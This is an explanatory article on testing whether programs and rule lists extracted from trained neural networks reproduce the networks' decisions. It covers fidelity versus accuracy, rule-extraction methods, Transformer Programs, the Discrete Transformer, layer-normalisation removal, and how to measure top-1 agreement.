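# Testing whether a compact rule-based program reproduces a neural network's decisions

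## What an exported program is and what it is compared with

An exported program is a runnable program or rule list derived from a trained neural network to reproduce the network's behaviour. It is one kind of surrogate, a simpler stand-in for a network or one of its parts. People export programs to make a network's decisions easier to understand. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, a large collection of numbers, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about how the network will decide. A person can work through a ten-line program by hand and predict its output on a new input. Those predictions apply to the network only if it makes the same decisions as the program.

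In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on tasks with a known right answer. One task was to name the most frequent character in a string. They translated a one-layer network and a four-layer network into programs, then shortened these much longer translations to three-line programs that are equivalent to each other. The program computes each character's share of the string and turns the shares into scores, so that the most frequent character scores highest and becomes the output. For the string "abacab", the shares are 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c, so the program outputs a.

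The networks count imperfectly. They were trained on strings of up to 50 characters and tested on strings of up to 150. The one-layer network was right on every test string within the trained lengths, on 99.7% of strings of 51 to 100 characters, and on 98.4% of strings of 101 to 150. A program that counted without error would therefore give a different answer from the network on 1.6% of the longest strings. It would count more accurately than the network, but it would not describe the network fully, because it would not reproduce the errors that someone debugging the network would care about most.

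### Inside a transformer

A transformer operates on tokens, the units that make up its input: single characters in the counting task, words or pieces of words in a language model. Training gives every token in the vocabulary an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. In the networks that Huang and colleagues use, modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2, every position in the string has a vector too, and the sum of the two starts the computation at position $i$:

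$$y_i = E_{x_i} + P_i$$

This running vector is the residual stream. Each later component takes the stream as input and adds its result to it. That result stays available to every later component, so the same information can often reach the output by several routes.

Attention heads carry information between positions. A head has learned matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It multiplies the vector at the current position by $Q$ to get a query, multiplies the vector at each position up to the current one by $K$ to get a key, and scores every query-key pair by the inner product:

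$$a_{ij} = (Q y_i)^\top (K y_j)$$

(Most implementations also divide the score by a constant.) The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds $\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} V y_j$ to the stream at position $i$. The query-key scores determine how much each position contributes to this sum, and multiplying by $V$ produces the vector it contributes. One head can do the counting by scoring all positions equally, because it then averages over the string, and if the token vectors are distinct enough, their average records how often each token occurs.

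MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each computes weighted sums of the vector's entries, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result to the stream. Layer normalisation rescales the input from the stream before it enters a head or an MLP. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by and adds learned constants. The division makes the network harder to turn into a program because the divisor changes with every input. The effect of one component's contribution therefore depends on everything else in the stream, and no fixed matrix reproduces the step exactly.

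After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each possible output token. A softmax can turn the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The network's decision is the token with the highest logit, so a program can reproduce every decision even if all its logits are wrong, as long as the same token ranks highest each time.

### Four routes from network to program

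One way to export a program is to fit rules to the network's input-output pairs without using its weights. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, describe the basic procedure, which is to train the network, replace the correct labels in the data with the network's outputs, and train a decision tree on the result. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule. In ordinary tree-building, every split divides the examples, so the lower branches are based on only a few. According to *X-TREPAN* (2015), TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses this by supplementing the training examples with further inputs that the network labels. It also grows the tree best-first, expanding whichever node most raises the tree's agreement with the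 network.

Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, objects that the network is an unnecessary step, since it is not fully accurate itself and one could train the tree on the original data instead. This is a reasonable objection if the goal is a good classifier. But another reason to extract rules is to find out what the network does, and the original labels don't help with that on any input where the network's output differs from them.

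A second route translates the weights. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, work through a toy network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe from colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Its inputs are five zeros and ones: $x_1, x_2$ for the colours and $y_1, y_2, y_3$ for the sizes. It has two hidden units, each a weighted sum followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero:

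$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 + x_2 + y_1 + 2y_2 + 2y_3 - 5)$$

$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2y_1 + 3y_2 + 3y_3 - 5)$$

Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $y_1 + y_2 + y_3 = 1$. Substituting these reduces the first sum to $3x_1 + y_2 + y_3 - 3$ and the second to $x_1 + y_2 + y_3 - 1$. Both units then output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for any other. The network classifies a tomato as ripe when the two outputs add up to at least 1. The rules are therefore that a red, medium tomato is ripe, a red, big tomato is ripe, and any other tomato is unripe. They match the network on all six possible tomatoes. The guarantee follows from the algebra, without sampling inputs, and Lal and Mithal extend it to larger networks of this type whose inputs are all categories.

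Huang and colleagues also start from the weights. They translate a transformer into a dialect of RASP, a programming language built around operations that a transformer can carry out. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

Researchers can also prepare a network for conversion while training it. Schaaf and colleagues add a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero and the weight vectors towards right angles with one another, so that a small decision tree can closely match the trained network. The tree describes that network and gives no information about one already trained without the penalty.

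The last route exports single components. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, record a head's attention weights on sample texts, prompt a language model to write Python functions that compute similar weights from the text alone, and select the best-fitting function. They can then run the original model with the function's weights in place of the head's own. The head's value matrix, the MLP layers and the rest of the network still run as before, so even the 1,664 programs that Hayes and colleagues produced, one for each head in four models, do not form a complete program for any of the models.

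Much of this already has names in the older literature on rule extraction. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988 and describe a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival. That literature calls a method "pedagogical", or black-box, if it uses only inputs and outputs, and "decompositional" if it derives rules for each unit inside the network and then joins them. Mixtures are "eclectic". TREPAN is pedagogical and NN2Rules is decompositional. The Python functions of Hayes and colleagues fall in between, because finding them requires opening the network, but each head is then treated as a small black box. These terms describe how someone obtained a program, not whether it matches the network.

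However a program is produced, a test must compare it with a fixed target model, meaning the exact network in a stated version and numerical precision. Further training can change the network's decisions, and so can storing its weights with fewer digits when the top two logits are close. Huang and colleagues simplify layer normalisation when producing their programs, but they correctly compare the results with the original network.

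### Agreement and accuracy

The vocabulary for judging extracted rules goes back to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. Schaaf and colleagues list its four measures of quality as accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency measures whether rules extracted after separate training runs classify test inputs the same way, so it concerns the training procedure more than any single network. People most often confuse accuracy with fidelity.

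Fidelity in this sense is top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs on which program and target model rank the same output first:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of inputs where program and model give the same output}}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

Accuracy compares either the program or the network with the correct answer. It is easily confused with agreement between the two, because the word "accuracy" is used for both. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, define fidelity as the accuracy of the approximation with respect to the original model's outputs. Huang and colleagues use "match accuracy" for a strict form of agreement that does not involve the correct answer and counts an input only if program and model match at every scored position.

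For example, a task might have two possible outputs and 100 test inputs, with a target model that is right on 90 of them. Four programs might compare with the model as follows.

| Program | Accuracy | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the same 10 inputs as the model | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong on 10 other inputs | 90% | 80% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on the model's 10 inputs and on 10 more | 80% | 90% |

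The top two programs are equally accurate, but their agreement with the model differs by 20 points. The bottom two agree with the model equally often, although one is always correct and the other is wrong twice as often as the model. With more than two possible outputs, agreement can be lower still for the program in the top row, because two systems can give different wrong outputs for the same input.

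The general limits take two steps. Where two systems give the same output, both are right or both are wrong, so that input adds the same amount to each accuracy. Any gap between the accuracies has to come from inputs on which the systems disagree. Systems with accuracies $a$ and $b$ therefore disagree on at least $|a-b|$ of the inputs. In the other direction, the systems agree wherever both are right, and that happens on at least $a + b - 1$ of the inputs (when this is positive). Together:

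$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

Townsend and colleagues extracted logic rules from an image-recognition network that classifies road scenes. On one set of three scene types, the network was right on 90.2% of test images and the program on 81.6%. From these accuracies alone, their agreement could be anywhere from 71.8% to 91.4%, and narrowing that range requires comparing their outputs directly.

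The same inequality also bounds a program's accuracy, given its agreement with the model. If a program agrees with a 90% accurate model on 95% of inputs, its own accuracy is between 85% and 95%. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019) similarly states that rules that approximate an accurate model well will also be accurate, but that accurate rules may approximate the model badly.

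When a model almost never errs on a task, high agreement is weak evidence that a program has anything to do with that particular network. Any program that solves the counting task will agree with the one-layer network on 98.4% of the longest strings, even if a person wrote it from the task description without examining the network. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program by hand for finding the most frequent tokens. Huang and colleagues accept a program as faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, so a correct hand-written program would pass. Agreement on the model's errors is stronger evidence, because those errors can't be predicted from the task description.

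A faithful program copies the model's mistakes, which is a defect for someone who wants a reliable classifier. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) credit Zhou and Johansson and colleagues with the view that rule extraction has two separate purposes, to explain a model's predictions or to obtain a readable predictor. Explanations are judged by fidelity and predictors by accuracy. They add that earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles (collections of decision trees that vote or average) reports predictive performance and neglects fidelity.

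Huang and colleagues tried to convert six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but failed on long ones. Five of them got no input of length 101 to 150 right. Conversion failed when the programs had to match the networks at all lengths, but succeeded for three of the six when they had to match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. On longer inputs, those three programs no longer match the networks' outputs, so the programs cannot explain why the networks fail there. A claim of agreement applies only to its declared domain, the stated set of inputs it covers, which here excluded the long inputs where the networks failed.

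### Compactness and inner workings

Andrews and colleagues' fourth measure, comprehensibility, is usually assessed by the number of rules, the number of conditions per rule, or the average number of tests needed to reach a decision. "Compactness" is a better word for this, since a short program can still be obscure. High agreement is easy to get without compactness, because a table that lists every possible input with the network's output agrees perfectly but explains nothing. For the tomato network, that table has six rows, while the rule-based program has two rules and a default. Lal and Mithal repeat a common judgement that decompositional methods have higher fidelity than pedagogical ones but are harder to understand.

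A count of lines or rules can also leave out some of what a program uses. The road-scene program has 31 rules with 171 conditions in total, which is small for an image classifier. But its conditions refer to whether certain pattern detectors inside the network are active, so the network's earlier layers still have to run. In the RASP dialect of Huang and colleagues, a single line can contain a whole matrix. Their program for sorting lists uses a vocabulary of 150 numbers, and one of its lines holds a matrix with a row and a column for each number, with room for more than 22,000 entries. The matrix has a readable pattern, so the program can still be understood, but the line count understates how much the program stores.

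The remaining quality is whether the program and the network compute their outputs in the same way. Suppose that strings contain only a and b and have odd length. One program counts both characters and outputs the more common one. Another sorts the string and outputs the middle character, which is always the more common one. For example, "aabab" sorts to "aaabb", whose middle character is a. The two programs give the same output on every such string but compute it differently. If a network counts, only the counting program describes its method, and comparing outputs cannot show this.

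Bonasera and Carrizosa credit Messalas and colleagues with the terms external and internal fidelity. External fidelity is agreement between the predictions of the surrogate and the model, while internal fidelity is agreement between the ways they reach those predictions and is much harder to assess. A common approach is to rank the input features by their importance to the model and by their importance to the surrogate, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. One measure of this correlation is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares how many pairs of features the rankings put in the same order and how many in opposite orders.

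Comparing feature importance rankings catches a surrogate that gets its answers from the wrong features. It would not distinguish the counting program from the sorting program if, as is common, importance is measured by altering a feature and recording how the output changes. Two programs that give the same output on every input also respond the same way to every alteration, so their rankings match even if they work differently inside. A test of inner workings has to change or remove a component of the network and check whether the corresponding change to the program has the same effect.

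## Converting a trained model into a program and checking the conversion

Before converting a network into a program, researchers usually restrict, round or retrain it until its parts are simple enough to write as code. Each change produces a new model, whose decisions may differ from those of the previous one. A program can therefore match the last model on every input and still differ from the original network it was meant to explain.

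Suppose someone rounds a network $M$ to get a simpler model $H$, then exports $H$ as a program $P$. Let $D(X, Y)$ be the share of inputs on which $X$ and $Y$ give different outputs. Wherever $P$ differs from $M$, either $P$ differs from $H$ or $H$ differs from $M$, so

$$|D(H, M) - D(P, H)| \;\le\; D(P, M) \;\le\; D(P, H) + D(H, M)$$

The lower bound allows for cases where $P$ differs from $H$ in a way that happens to restore $M$'s output. If the export is exact, $D(P, H) = 0$ and the two bounds are equal, so the program disagrees with the original network exactly as often as the rounded model does. An exact export therefore doesn't show whether the earlier steps preserved the network's decisions.

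### Transformer Programs

One way to make conversion easy is to train a network for it from the start. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer, called a Transformer Program, in which almost every part corresponds to a piece of Python code. Its residual stream is a list of named variables, which keeps apart information from different sources that would overlap in an ordinary transformer. Each variable takes one of $k$ values and has its own $k$ slots, with a 1 in the slot for its current value and 0 in the others (a "one-hot" vector). The list starts with two variables, the token and its position, and each attention head appends a new one.

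A head reads three variables as its query, key and value. Its matching rule is a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row, so each query value matches exactly one key value. At every position, the head finds the nearest position whose key value matches the query value and copies the value variable from there. If nothing matches, it copies from the first position in the string. This is hard attention, which selects a single position, whereas a softmax would give every position some weight.

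Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with strings of alternating letters and numbers that end in a letter. The model must output the number that followed that letter earlier in the string, so the right answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1. They trained a network with two layers and one attention head per layer. The first head copies the previous token to each position, so each number is stored with the letter before it. The second head uses the current token as its query and the copied letter as its key. At the final "a", it finds the number stored with an "a" and copies 1. The network was right on every test string. Each head converts to a short Python function made of if statements.

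The MLP layers become lookup tables. Each MLP reads two variables and outputs one, so with $k$ values per variable it has only $k^2$ possible inputs. Running it on all of them fills the table, which has 64 entries when $k$ is 8. Some heads count matching positions instead of copying a value from one position. These counts are whole numbers within a known range, so the layers that read them also fit in tables. Only the final classifier stays numerical. It gives every variable a learned weight for each possible answer, adds up the contributions, and picks the answer with the highest total.

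Training such a network is difficult because gradient descent changes weights in small steps, and nothing lies between "read the token" and "read the position". During training, each component therefore reads a weighted mixture of the candidates. Each candidate $i$ has a learned score $\phi_i$, and its weight in the mixture is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\phi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

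where $g_i$ is random noise that makes the network try different choices and $\tau$ is the temperature. Without the noise, three candidates with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 45%, 32% and 23% at a temperature of 3. At a temperature of 0.1, the first gets more than 99.99%. Training starts hot and cools gradually, a process called annealing. At the end, Friedman and colleagues keep the highest-scoring candidate for each choice and translate the resulting discrete network into Python.

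Friedman and colleagues describe the Python program as functionally identical to the transformer. This claim applies to the discrete network, not to the soft network that existed during training or to an ordinary transformer trained on the same task. Ordinary transformers were more accurate on most of the tasks, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Transformer Programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven small tasks, including sorting, but only 75.69% when ranking tokens by frequency. Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to training, because for many of the tasks a person can write a Transformer Program that is always right, but training doesn't produce one.

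The exported code can also be long. A program for sorting strings of up to eight tokens had about 300 lines, excluding the classifier's weights, and relied on many small heuristics, such as checking for a 1 near the start. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained larger networks to rank tokens by frequency, and the resulting programs had over 2,000 lines.

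### What rounding can change

Lee and colleagues separately evaluate the soft model, the hard neural model produced by rounding every choice, and the Python program. Rounding can do a lot of damage. If a head reads a mixture of 60% one variable and 40% another, later components can learn to use information from both, but the hard model keeps only the first variable.

Lee and colleagues' clearest example is a network that adds numbers of one or two digits. After 71 epochs (passes through the training data), the soft model got the whole output right on 90.50% of examples, a measure called sequence accuracy. The program they extracted from the weights saved at that epoch got all the answer digits right on only 14.16% of 5,000 examples.

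The two accuracies differ by 76.34 percentage points. If both were measured on the same inputs with the same scoring, the soft model and the program would have to disagree on at least that share of inputs. But the scoring differs. When an answer is short, the network has to put a filler token in each unused output position. The soft model's scorer counts a wrong filler token as an error, while the program's scorer checks only the answer digits. This difference can't explain the drop, because ignoring filler could only have raised the soft model's score.

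A larger problem is that Lee and colleagues don't state whether the soft model's score comes from the same 5,000 examples. If both sets are random samples from the same distribution, the bound still holds approximately, since chance alone would move a score from 5,000 examples by about half a point. But if one set has more two-digit numbers, the inputs may differ in difficulty and no bound follows. The figures are strong evidence that the program adds much worse than the soft model did, but they don't measure how often the two disagree. Running both on the same additions would measure that, and scoring the hard neural model on them too would show whether the drop in score comes from rounding the choices or from writing the Python.

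Continued training did not preserve the early score either, and the same run ended at 56.12% after 500 epochs. Lee and colleagues' default schedule lowers the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 by a constant factor per epoch. Over 500 epochs, the temperature would still be about 1.3 at epoch 71, when most choices could still be mixtures. The network learned to add well using mixtures, then lost much of that ability as the choices sharpened. For this reason, Lee and colleagues judge a program by the final checkpoint of an annealed run, not the checkpoint with the best soft score.

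Even a fully annealed run can end with a low score. In another task, the network had to output, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as that token. Lee and colleagues trained it five times with different random seeds. Every soft model peaked above 99.89%, but the final scores were 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%.

Published results may come from a different version of the model than a reader would expect. Lee and colleagues list a sequence accuracy of 57.60% for a network trained on extra examples of frequency ranking, beside the length of the shortest input on which it fails. They explain in the appendix that they measured the accuracy on the soft model but confirmed the failures by running the Python program.

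### The Discrete Transformer

Lookup tables work only for variables with a limited number of values. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extend the approach to real numbers with an architecture that they call the Discrete Transformer. Each variable in its stream is a single number. A component that needs two inputs selects them from the stream $h$ with a matrix of scores:

$$u = S(W_{\text{read}}, \tau)\, h$$

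The function $S$ turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. As the temperature $\tau$ falls, each row approaches a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, and $u$ becomes an exact copy of two variables.

An attention head in this network works as a pointer. It scores positions by comparing one query number with one key number, adds a learned preference for certain distances, and copies the number at the highest-scoring position unchanged. Sub-MLPs, very small networks that normally read two numbers and output one, do all the arithmetic. The final answer is a weighted sum of everything in the stream.

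Zhang and colleagues extract the program by inferring what each component does from its recorded behaviour. For a head, they test on validation data whether it always copies from a fixed distance back, such as the previous position, and whether it copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. Neither test requires a perfect match. A head passes the first test if enough of its attention falls on a single distance, so it can still pass if it departs from the rule at a few positions. The program then omits those exceptions.

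For a sub-MLP, they record its inputs and outputs and run PySR, a symbolic regression tool that searches for a formula to fit the data by repeatedly altering and combining candidate formulas. They then assemble the program backwards from the final weighted sum, dropping variables with very small weights and replacing each remaining variable with its formula or pointer. They repeat this for the variables in those formulas until only the input is left.

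One of their networks computes parity: it outputs 1 if the current bit $a$ and the previous bit $b$ differ, and 0 otherwise. Two heads both fetch $b$, and a sub-MLP computes $m$. With coefficients printed to two decimals and the two copies of $b$ combined, the extracted program is

$$m = 3.57\,(b - 0.41)(a - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$\text{output} = -0.56\,m + 0.17\,a + 0.17\,b$$

Multiplying this out gives roughly $0.99a + 0.99b - 2.00ab + 0.01$. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to $a + b - 2ab$, which is exactly 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The simplified formula gives the same rounded answers as the printed program for all four pairs of bits, but the small differences in their coefficients would matter more on larger numbers.

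On 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were right on every test example after rounding. The exceptions were binary addition (99% correct), checking for balanced parentheses (98%), dividing a binary number by three (67%), and simulating motion in a magnetic field (2%). On five tasks with continuous values, such as computing a moving average, the root mean squared error ranged from $4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's operators can't express, so these results apply to tasks chosen to suit the method.

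The RMSE used to assess the extraction's faithfulness appears to measure distance from the correct answer rather than from the network's output. A network without attention heads has no access to the previous bit, so its best output on parity is always 0.5, which is 0.5 from the correct answer. The reported error for such networks is 0.500, even though they yielded no valid program. On division by three, the program's error of 0.469 is also the square root of the network's mean squared training error, 0.220.

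When the network and the program are both almost perfect, they must agree on almost every input, so the distinction between similar accuracy and agreement matters little. On the magnetic-field task, both have large errors of about the same size, but that doesn't show that they make the same errors.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the architecture on three tasks. The table shows how many of three training runs gave a valid program, the program's length, and the mean RMSE. In the "spring" task, the network simulates a spring and needs values from two earlier steps.

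| Layers, heads per layer, sub-MLPs per layer | Sum of last two numbers | Spring | Parity of last two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 | 0/3, error 0.315 | 0/3, error 12.5 | 0/3, error 0.500 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3/3, 22 lines, error 0 | 0/3, error 9.20 | 0/3, error 0.485 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3/3, 25 lines, error 0.000004 | 0/3, error 9.18 | 3/3, 25 lines, error 0.0000002 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 3/3, 28 lines, error 0.000001 | 3/3, 28 lines, error 0.0000007 | 3/3, 34 lines, error 0.0023 |
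| 4, 2, 2 | 3/3, 64 lines, error 0.184 | 3/3, 64 lines, error 0.0012 | 3/3, 68 lines, error 0.0025 |
| 4, 8, 8 | 3/3, 123 lines, error 0.0006 | 3/3, 115 lines, error 0.0021 | 3/3, 102 lines, error 0.0023 |

Conversion fails until the network has the parts the task needs. Adding two numbers requires one attention head to fetch the earlier number, parity also requires a sub-MLP, and the spring task requires two heads. Extra parts mostly make the program longer, because several heads learn to fetch the same number. A valid program can still have a noticeable error, such as 0.184 for the four-layer network that adds two numbers.

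Penalizing the output weights during training removes much of the redundancy. In a network with four layers, four heads and four sub-MLPs per layer, the penalty shortened the parity program from 85 lines to 42 and the spring program from 96 to 34, with errors of 0.009 and 0.0001. The penalty also changes the network, so the shorter program describes a different model from the one trained without it.

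The number of inputs per sub-MLP also matters. A small network failed to compute the parity of three bits when each sub-MLP had two inputs (error 0.469), but succeeded when each had three (error 0.000003).

Some heads match neither pattern. Zhang and colleagues describe them as noise or redundancy and trace two examples. In a network that computes the AND of two bits, one head has a disordered attention pattern, but no later component or the final sum uses its output, so leaving it out cannot change any answer. The other example is disconnected in the same way.

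That argument covers only heads whose output is never read by a later part of the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of two patterns is incomplete. To handle a task of looking up a value by its key, they had to add a third kind of head, which searches for an equal key. For running averages, they kept soft attention and treated averaging as a separate operation. A head that matches no pattern may therefore be doing something that isn't on the list. If anything reads that head's output, the program needs testing with and without the head, even if the output is small.

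They also tracked the gap between the soft and hard models during training, measured as the loss (average error on the training objective) after rounding every choice minus the soft model's loss. The gap closed slightly after the soft loss fell, as the network settled on its final choices, so rounding can still damage a network whose soft loss is already low. Slower cooling helped in large networks. On the spring task, extending cooling from 25 to 100 epochs cut the mean squared error from 0.0037 to 0.0000004.

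### Changing an ordinary network before export

Other researchers start from an ordinary transformer and change the parts that are hardest to convert into a program. They often change layer normalisation, because its divisor varies with the input.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimated each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in the smallest GPT-2 model. They used the common shortcut of holding layer normalisation's divisor fixed, and the estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model without layer normalisation.

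To remove the normalisation, Baroni and colleagues replace the divisor (the standard deviation of the stream's entries) with a fixed number $s$, its average over a batch of text. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model beyond repair, so they do it one place at a time and fine-tune (train further) in between. Once $s$ is fixed, the rest is linear algebra. For a stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries, subtracting the mean is multiplication by the matrix $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. If the next layer multiplies by $W$ and adds $b$, then

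$$W\Big(\gamma \odot \frac{Cx}{s} + \beta\Big) + b = \Big(\tfrac{1}{s}\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\Big)x + (W\beta + b)$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned constants of the normalisation step and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The right-hand side is a single matrix and a single constant vector, so the normalisation step disappears into the next layer. This is called folding, and in exact arithmetic it changes nothing.

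Removing normalisation therefore takes two steps, which need different tests. Fine-tuning with a fixed $s$ changes the model's weights and can change its decisions, while folding only rewrites the fine-tuned model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports figures that allow the two steps to be assessed separately. Somani started from a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with attention and MLP functions chosen to be easier to verify, and removed all 25 of its normalisation operations over 5,000 training steps. After folding, its loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was 3.2056, which is 0.0087 higher than before. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so the increase corresponds to a fall of about 0.9% in the typical probability.

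The 0.0087 increase in loss combines the effect of removing normalisation with that of 5,000 extra training steps. Baroni and colleagues separated these effects by fine-tuning a control copy of each model for equally long with its normalisation intact. On OpenWebText, the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.1006 originally, 3.0797 after removal, and 3.0126 in the control. The loss after removal was therefore lower than the original loss but 0.0671 higher than the control's. Somani compares his model with the checkpoint he started from, so if the extra training lowered the loss, removing normalisation raised it by more than 0.0087.

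A small change in average loss is also weak evidence about individual decisions, since a model can improve on some tokens and get worse on others. Baroni and colleagues warn that their modified models resemble the originals but do not match them exactly. An average on one dataset can also miss rare failures. The loss of their largest modified model was only 0.0253 higher than the original's on filtered text, which excluded passages containing tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, such as control characters. On the unfiltered text, the average loss rose from 2.44 to 130.22, while the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A few passages on which the model was extremely overconfident caused nearly all of the increase in the average.

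Folding should be exact, but Somani's first comparison of the model before and after it found a large discrepancy. The cause was BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Folding changes the order of operations, which can change the result when numbers are rounded to so few digits. For example, BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two ones first and then adding their sum to 256 gives 258.

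Somani repeated the fold in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the two versions in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest difference in any logit was $6.58 \times 10^{-5}$, the loss changed by $3.67 \times 10^{-5}$, and top-1 agreement was 1.000. So the folding error is about 0.4% of the 0.0087 increase in loss, and almost all of the rest comes from fine-tuning.

The logit error also explains the perfect agreement. If no logit changes by more than $\epsilon$, the gap between two logits changes by at most $2\epsilon$. On the tested text, folding could therefore change a decision only where the top two logits were within about 0.00013 of each other. The agreement is between the fine-tuned model before and after folding, so it doesn't show that the folded model agrees with the one that still had layer normalisation.

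It also applies to 32-bit arithmetic. A model run in BF16 is a separate target and needs its own comparison. Somani uses 32-bit arithmetic for the later checks and exports the parts he wants to prove things about as exact fractions. His proofs are about this exact version, so it also has to be compared with the running one. For a small circuit that he later built from the model, the two matched to within $1.11 \times 10^{-8}$ on the relevant logits.

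### A checklist for conversion

1. Name the target model. Say whether it is the original network, a soft checkpoint at a given epoch, the rounded network or a fine-tuned copy. Keep the weights and publish a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), as Somani does, so that others can test against the same model.
2. Fix the precision. State the number format on both sides of each comparison. If an exact rewriting step appears to cause a large error, repeat the comparison with more digits before looking for a mistake in the algebra, then check the format in which people will run the model.
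3. Compare each adjacent pair of objects, then the first with the last. Use the same inputs and the same scoring throughout, and count differing outputs directly as well as reporting accuracy or loss.

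## Measuring how often the program and the model choose the same output

With a fixed target model and a program that runs, the basic test is to give both the same inputs and count how often they choose the same output. Suppose that on input $i$ the model gives output $j$ the score $z^M_{ij}$ and the program gives it $z^P_{ij}$. Over $n$ inputs, top-1 agreement is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_j z^M_{ij} = \arg\max_j z^P_{ij}\Big\}$$

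where arg max picks the highest-scoring output and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two choices match and 0 when they don't. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use this formula to compare networks in distillation, where a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". If a program's rules name an output without scoring the alternatives, that output takes the place of the program's arg max.

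The formula leaves several choices open, and each of them can move the result by many points.

### What counts as a match

The measured agreement usually depends most on the sample of inputs. Suppose a program agrees with a network on every string of up to 50 characters, on 95% of strings of 51 to 100, and on 75% of strings of 101 to 150. Its agreement is 90% on a sample with equal numbers from each group, 100% on the shortest group alone, and 75% on the longest alone. Each figure is correct for the inputs it covers, so testers should report how they drew the inputs. Scores from two tests also aren't directly comparable if the sample changed between them. When Lee and colleagues retrained their frequency-ranking network on examples with more ties, they put more ties in the test set too, and they warn that the change in score doesn't isolate the effect of the new training examples.

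Many models produce an output at every position, so the evaluator must choose which positions to count. Huang and colleagues compare every position where the network received a training signal. Lee and colleagues define a scoring mask for each task that leaves out padding and the markers at the start and end of a string. Including easy positions raises the score. If an output has three answer digits and three filler tokens, and the program matches the model on all the filler but only 80% of the digits, agreement is 90% with the filler and 80% without it.

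A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, but a tester may compare only a few of them, such as "he" and "she" in a test of pronouns. The agreement rate on this short list can be higher or lower than the rate over the full vocabulary. If the model ranks "the" first and the program ranks "a" first, they disagree over the full vocabulary, though both may rank "she" above "he". If both rank "the" first, they agree over the full vocabulary, though they may order the pronouns differently. A tester who uses a short list can therefore claim agreement only on the choice between the listed tokens.

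Some models choose a set of outputs rather than one. When several symbols can legally come next, the networks of Huang and colleagues give each symbol its own yes-or-no score, so the decision is a set of allowed symbols. For these networks, it makes more sense to count a match only when the whole sets are the same than to compare the top-scoring symbols.

Measuring agreement requires a rule for breaking ties between the program's outputs. A program that counts characters gives a and b exactly the same score on "abab", while a network's logits are almost never exactly equal. Many arg max functions return whichever tied output comes first in the list, so reordering the vocabulary could change the agreement. Rounding can also create ties. On one input, a program that Lee and colleagues extracted gave two answers the scores 13.77100 and 13.76628. Both round to 13.77 at two decimals, so the tie-breaking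 rule would then decide the output. An evaluation should therefore compare unrounded scores, state the tie-breaking rule, and report how many inputs were tied. If 3% of inputs were tied, using a different rule could change the agreement by at most three percentage points.

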